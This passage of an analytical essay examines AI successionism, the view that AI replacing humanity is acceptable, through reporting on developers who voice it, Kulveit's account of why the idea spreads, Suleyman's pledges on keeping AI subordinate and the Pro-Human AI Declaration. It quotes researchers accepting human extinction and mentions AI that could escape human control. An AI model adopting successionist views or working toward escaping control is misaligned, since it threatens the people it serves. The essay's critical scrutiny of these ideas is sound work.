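By contrast, in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, Barnett considers a person who wants the greatest total well-being over the very long run, whichever species enjoys it. He argues that such a person has no built-in reason to prefer a future run by biological humans to one run by highly intelligent AI. But he also says that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, even if the AI systems that replaced them mattered just as much morally.

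Critch's case rests more on attachment than on any claim that machines lack consciousness. He can't easily make that claim, because he says in his comments that he is 90% sure language models have several of the things people mean by consciousness, including introspection and a sense of purpose. He calls sacrificing humanity for a transhumanist future "unnecessarily disloyal", and says he works for the futures in which humanity survives because the others do not contain him, his friends, his family or the rest of humanity. Many people will find that sufficient, but a strict utilitarian will not, and could reasonably refuse to sign a broad statement while wishing no harm to anyone now living.

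Much of this dispute goes away if the commitment is as narrow as Critch's definition of successionism, which covers only human extinction within our lifetimes. A leader could promise to oppose that outcome and leave the distant future open. More leaders could honestly sign this narrow version, but it would allow a company to work towards human extinction as long as that took longer than our lifetimes.

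Another weakness of broad wording is that leaders could sign the same pledge while meaning different things by "humanity." Critch has made a similar argument about consciousness, saying that people agree it is valuable partly because each uses the word for a different mental process that they prize. One leader might take "humanity" to mean the people now alive, another their descendants, and a third any mind that carries on human culture, including an artificial one. All three could sign sincerely, and the third could then build AI to replace humans without feeling that they had broken the pledge.

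## Reporting, declarations and company statements in 2025 and 2026

Critch's request is worth making only if some AI developers accept human extinction and the heads of their companies haven't already clearly rejected it. When he wrote his essay, his evidence about developers came mostly from private conversations with them. Reporters have since heard similar things, and the head of Microsoft AI has come close to making the statement Critch wants.

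### Successionists in AI development

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published David Price's essay about "cheerful apocalyptics". In the excerpts on Slashdot, Price says their position is niche but has influential believers. He came to the subject through a post by Sutton, and later asked him whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton thought it would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back". That is a demanding condition, and he gave no date. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's summary of the essay, has a headline that overstates it, because Sutton was neither hoping for extinction nor keeping his views secret.

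Price also asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it, how common the idea was. Lanier said AI researchers often discussed it at dinners and parties. He thought few people believed it, but that those few "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence." Like Critch, he based this on conversations and gave no count.

The believers Price names don't fit Lanier's description well. Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't make the decisions at big technology firms or design their models. Page is a former chief executive of Google. Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to become a "worthy successor" to humankind, is an entrepreneur and market researcher. Lanier didn't name any successionists who hold powerful jobs at the leading labs.

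Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The reporter Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she quote only keynote speakers by name. She described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because AI systems had learned from human writing.

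This closely matches what Critch says he heard, and a reporter got it first-hand. It doesn't show when the researcher expects extinction, or whether he has any influence over his company's plans. The guest list is much weaker evidence, because people go to events for many reasons. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should be "just a tool for us." Even some of those who stayed for drinks wanted to merge with machines or keep a version of humanity going. Samuel doesn't report how many lab employees came, and a count would reveal little about the industry, since a symposium on worthy successors will attract people who like the idea.

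Samuel nevertheless writes that successionism is "not a fringe view". Her evidence that prominent technologists have embraced e/acc includes a post in which Sam Altman told the movement's founder, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Altman was boasting about speed, perhaps jokingly, and the post doesn't show whether he thinks people should survive.

In a podcast recorded on 4 June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun told the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, that she had been asking researchers at the leading AI labs, both friends and strangers, to talk off the record for an hour each about AI and its effects. She said she had also heard influential people in AI express indifference to humans losing control, or even a preference for it, in casual conversation. One man at a conference worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI. Another told her he was much more interested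 in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

Neither man clearly fits Critch's definition. The first was talking about who should govern and the second about what interested him, and a person can hold either attitude without accepting that everyone will die. Sun doesn't think the belief is common in the labs. Her impression deserves some weight because she has talked to many researchers, but she doesn't mention asking them all about it. She did ask them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost everyone had no idea. If she had asked them about extinction in the same way, she would have at least a rough count of how many hold the belief.

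The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry "want to see humanity replaced by AI", which they see as the next step in evolution. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he was explaining why companies keep building something their own chief executives fear, and he also mentioned money and the belief that somebody else will build it anyway. Krueger said that people in the industry had made many public comments in favour of replacement, but he didn't list any in that answer, so his testimony adds an informed opinion but no new cases.

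These accounts are strong evidence that successionists work in AI development, but none of them supports an estimate of what percentage of developers hold that view. A fairly small survey could narrow Critch's range of 1 to 10%. Out of 100 developers picked at random, about one would accept human extinction if the low figure were right, and about ten if the high one were. It would be difficult to get labs to allow a random sample and to get successionists to answer honestly.

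### Why the idea might appeal to developers

In the same month as Price's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit posted *The Memetics of AI Successionism* on LessWrong to explain why the view might spread whether or not it is true. Critch's word was in wider use by then. Kulveit doesn't mention Critch, though at least one other writer on the forum credits him with the word.

Kulveit starts from the idea that beliefs can catch on because they relieve discomfort, and he thinks AI developers feel a lot of it. Most of them know the argument that people would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own, yet they are working to build such minds, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. He also points to the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the long experience that technology usually makes life better.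 He expects the tension to be greatest among people close to AGI development, and to grow as AGI approaches.

People then recombine ideas they already know, and the combinations that ease the tension spread. Successionism eases it very well because developers who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Its component ideas were already familiar: disgust at human cruelty, the extension of moral concern to new groups, the notion that AI systems are our children, and the belief that progress can't be stopped. Several match attitudes on Critch's list. Kulveit also thinks chatbots may spread milder versions of successionism, for instance when they claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership between humans and AI.

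Kulveit acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to resolve the tension. Developers more often tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the "good guys" to build AGI first. He doesn't discuss the difficulty this creates for public commitments. Employees of a lab that has promised not to replace humanity might find it easier to believe they are the good guys, and so feel less troubled about racing ahead.

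His theory could be tested, because it implies that successionism should be more common inside AI labs than outside them, and increasingly so over time. He supports it with quotations rather than measurements, and not all of the people he quotes are successionists. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, insists that people will always be "the masters of technology".

One reader objected that it was bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. The reader thought someone could write much the same essay about the appeal of AI safety, and saw Kulveit's essay as a "new weapon" for one side in a fight between two sets of ideas. Another reader strongly disagreed and called the essay a brilliant analysis of how people come to want something dangerous. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread, and accepted that he could have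 used several different examples. He said he had found that readers didn't see the point of the theory without an example.

The first reader's objection is a good one. Kulveit says he will set aside whether successionists are right, but he also calls their views "both false and dangerous" and leaves his reasons to a short appendix. A belief can be both comforting and true, so explaining why people might find successionism soothing doesn't answer the argument for it. Someone who shares Barnett's doubts about preferring biological humans still needs that answer.

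Kulveit gives part of an answer in the appendix. He points out that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some kind of handover might one day be good, and then treat it as support for whatever handover is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. Someone who would accept the happier of Scott Alexander's two futures can still reject that step. Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

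### What the head of Microsoft AI has said

On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes this as extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy. He writes that humanity should remain "at the top of the food chain" and that his company believes "humans matter more than AI".

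This is much more explicit than the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which someone hoping for worthy machine successors could have signed. Suleyman also speaks for his company, not only himself. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) goes further and says that AI must "forever" remain subordinate to humanity. That would exclude extinction within our lifetimes and also distant futures that Alexander might accept.

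Suleyman spoke most clearly against replacing humanity in a later interview. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI Chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says "it's crazy to actually declare"* quotes him as saying that superintelligence "should not be about replacing or threatening our species." The headline is misleading, because he meant it was crazy to have to say this at all. In an announcement quoted by TelecomTalk, he described humanist superintelligence as AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it", but there he could have been talking about jobs.

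In December Suleyman came closest to the other part of a public commitment, a promise not to work towards replacement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reports his promise to stop developing any system that could "run away from us". This commits Microsoft to a course of action, but only on loss of control. It wouldn't stop the company from selling obedient AI to firms that were gradually automating people out of the economy, which Critch considers the larger danger. Suleyman's November post says that AI should support human roles and "not take them away", but as part of a vision, not as a reason to stop work.

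It is also unclear when the promise would take effect. Suleyman wrote in November that he had met nobody who could give a reassuring account of how to keep a constantly self-improving superintelligence safe. Taken literally, that statement and the promise together mean that Microsoft shouldn't build one. His preference for narrower systems partly fits that conclusion, but the promise, as quoted, leaves Microsoft to judge which systems could run away.

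Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. If it keeps that promise, it will have to give up some capability. Suleyman admits that competition makes this hard, because less safe systems may develop faster. He thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate, starting with developers being open about their vision. This is close to the common-knowledge argument for public commitments, though he doesn't mention Critch.

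Suleyman told Bloomberg that his position was "kind of a novel position in the industry", and in the interview quoted by Windows Central he said he saw many signs that people don't always agree with it. He named no one who disagreed, and he has a commercial reason to present Microsoft as the humane alternative, so his remarks are weak evidence about his rivals. Only their own statements could show whether the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have rejected the replacement of humanity as plainly as he has.

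### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Suleyman's name also appears on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, released it on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes the backers as a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The declaration's website lists 908 individual signers and 313 organisations, and most prominently features Suleyman, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice.

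*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) warns in its preamble of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. It adds that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." The signers didn't necessarily endorse that sentence. In the PDF version, the institute puts its own name under the preamble, and the signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow.

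None of the principles mentions replacing humanity, but some would make it difficult. They require that people stay in control of AI and be able to shut powerful systems down. They also oppose designing AI systems that would deserve legal personhood, which seems to rule out Faggella's worthy successor. Some signers probably care most about AI replacing workers. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, added its own statement, which discusses jobs, bargaining rights and training but doesn't mention extinction.

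The word "altering" also makes the preamble broader than Critch's complaint. Critch objects to transhumanists who would sacrifice humanity, but he hopes his own company will work on extending human life. A pledge that equated changing people with replacing them could put off many who agree with him about extinction.

Suleyman's signature shows how loosely signatories can interpret "the spirit". One principle calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, yet Suleyman runs a team set up to build a form of superintelligence. He might reply that the ban targets a different kind of system, but no one can tell from his signature whether he supports it. Futurism's *Steves Unite* had listed him and Altman among the notable people who hadn't signed an earlier letter on superintelligence, apparently the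 October 2025 declaration that Mowshowitz discussed. He may have changed his mind since, or found the looser terms easier to accept.

His signature doesn't commit Microsoft either, and it is unconfirmed whether any frontier lab is among the 313 organisations. The individual signers include a research engineer at Google DeepMind and two software engineers at Meta. Like the lab staff at Faggella's symposium, they don't speak for their employers.
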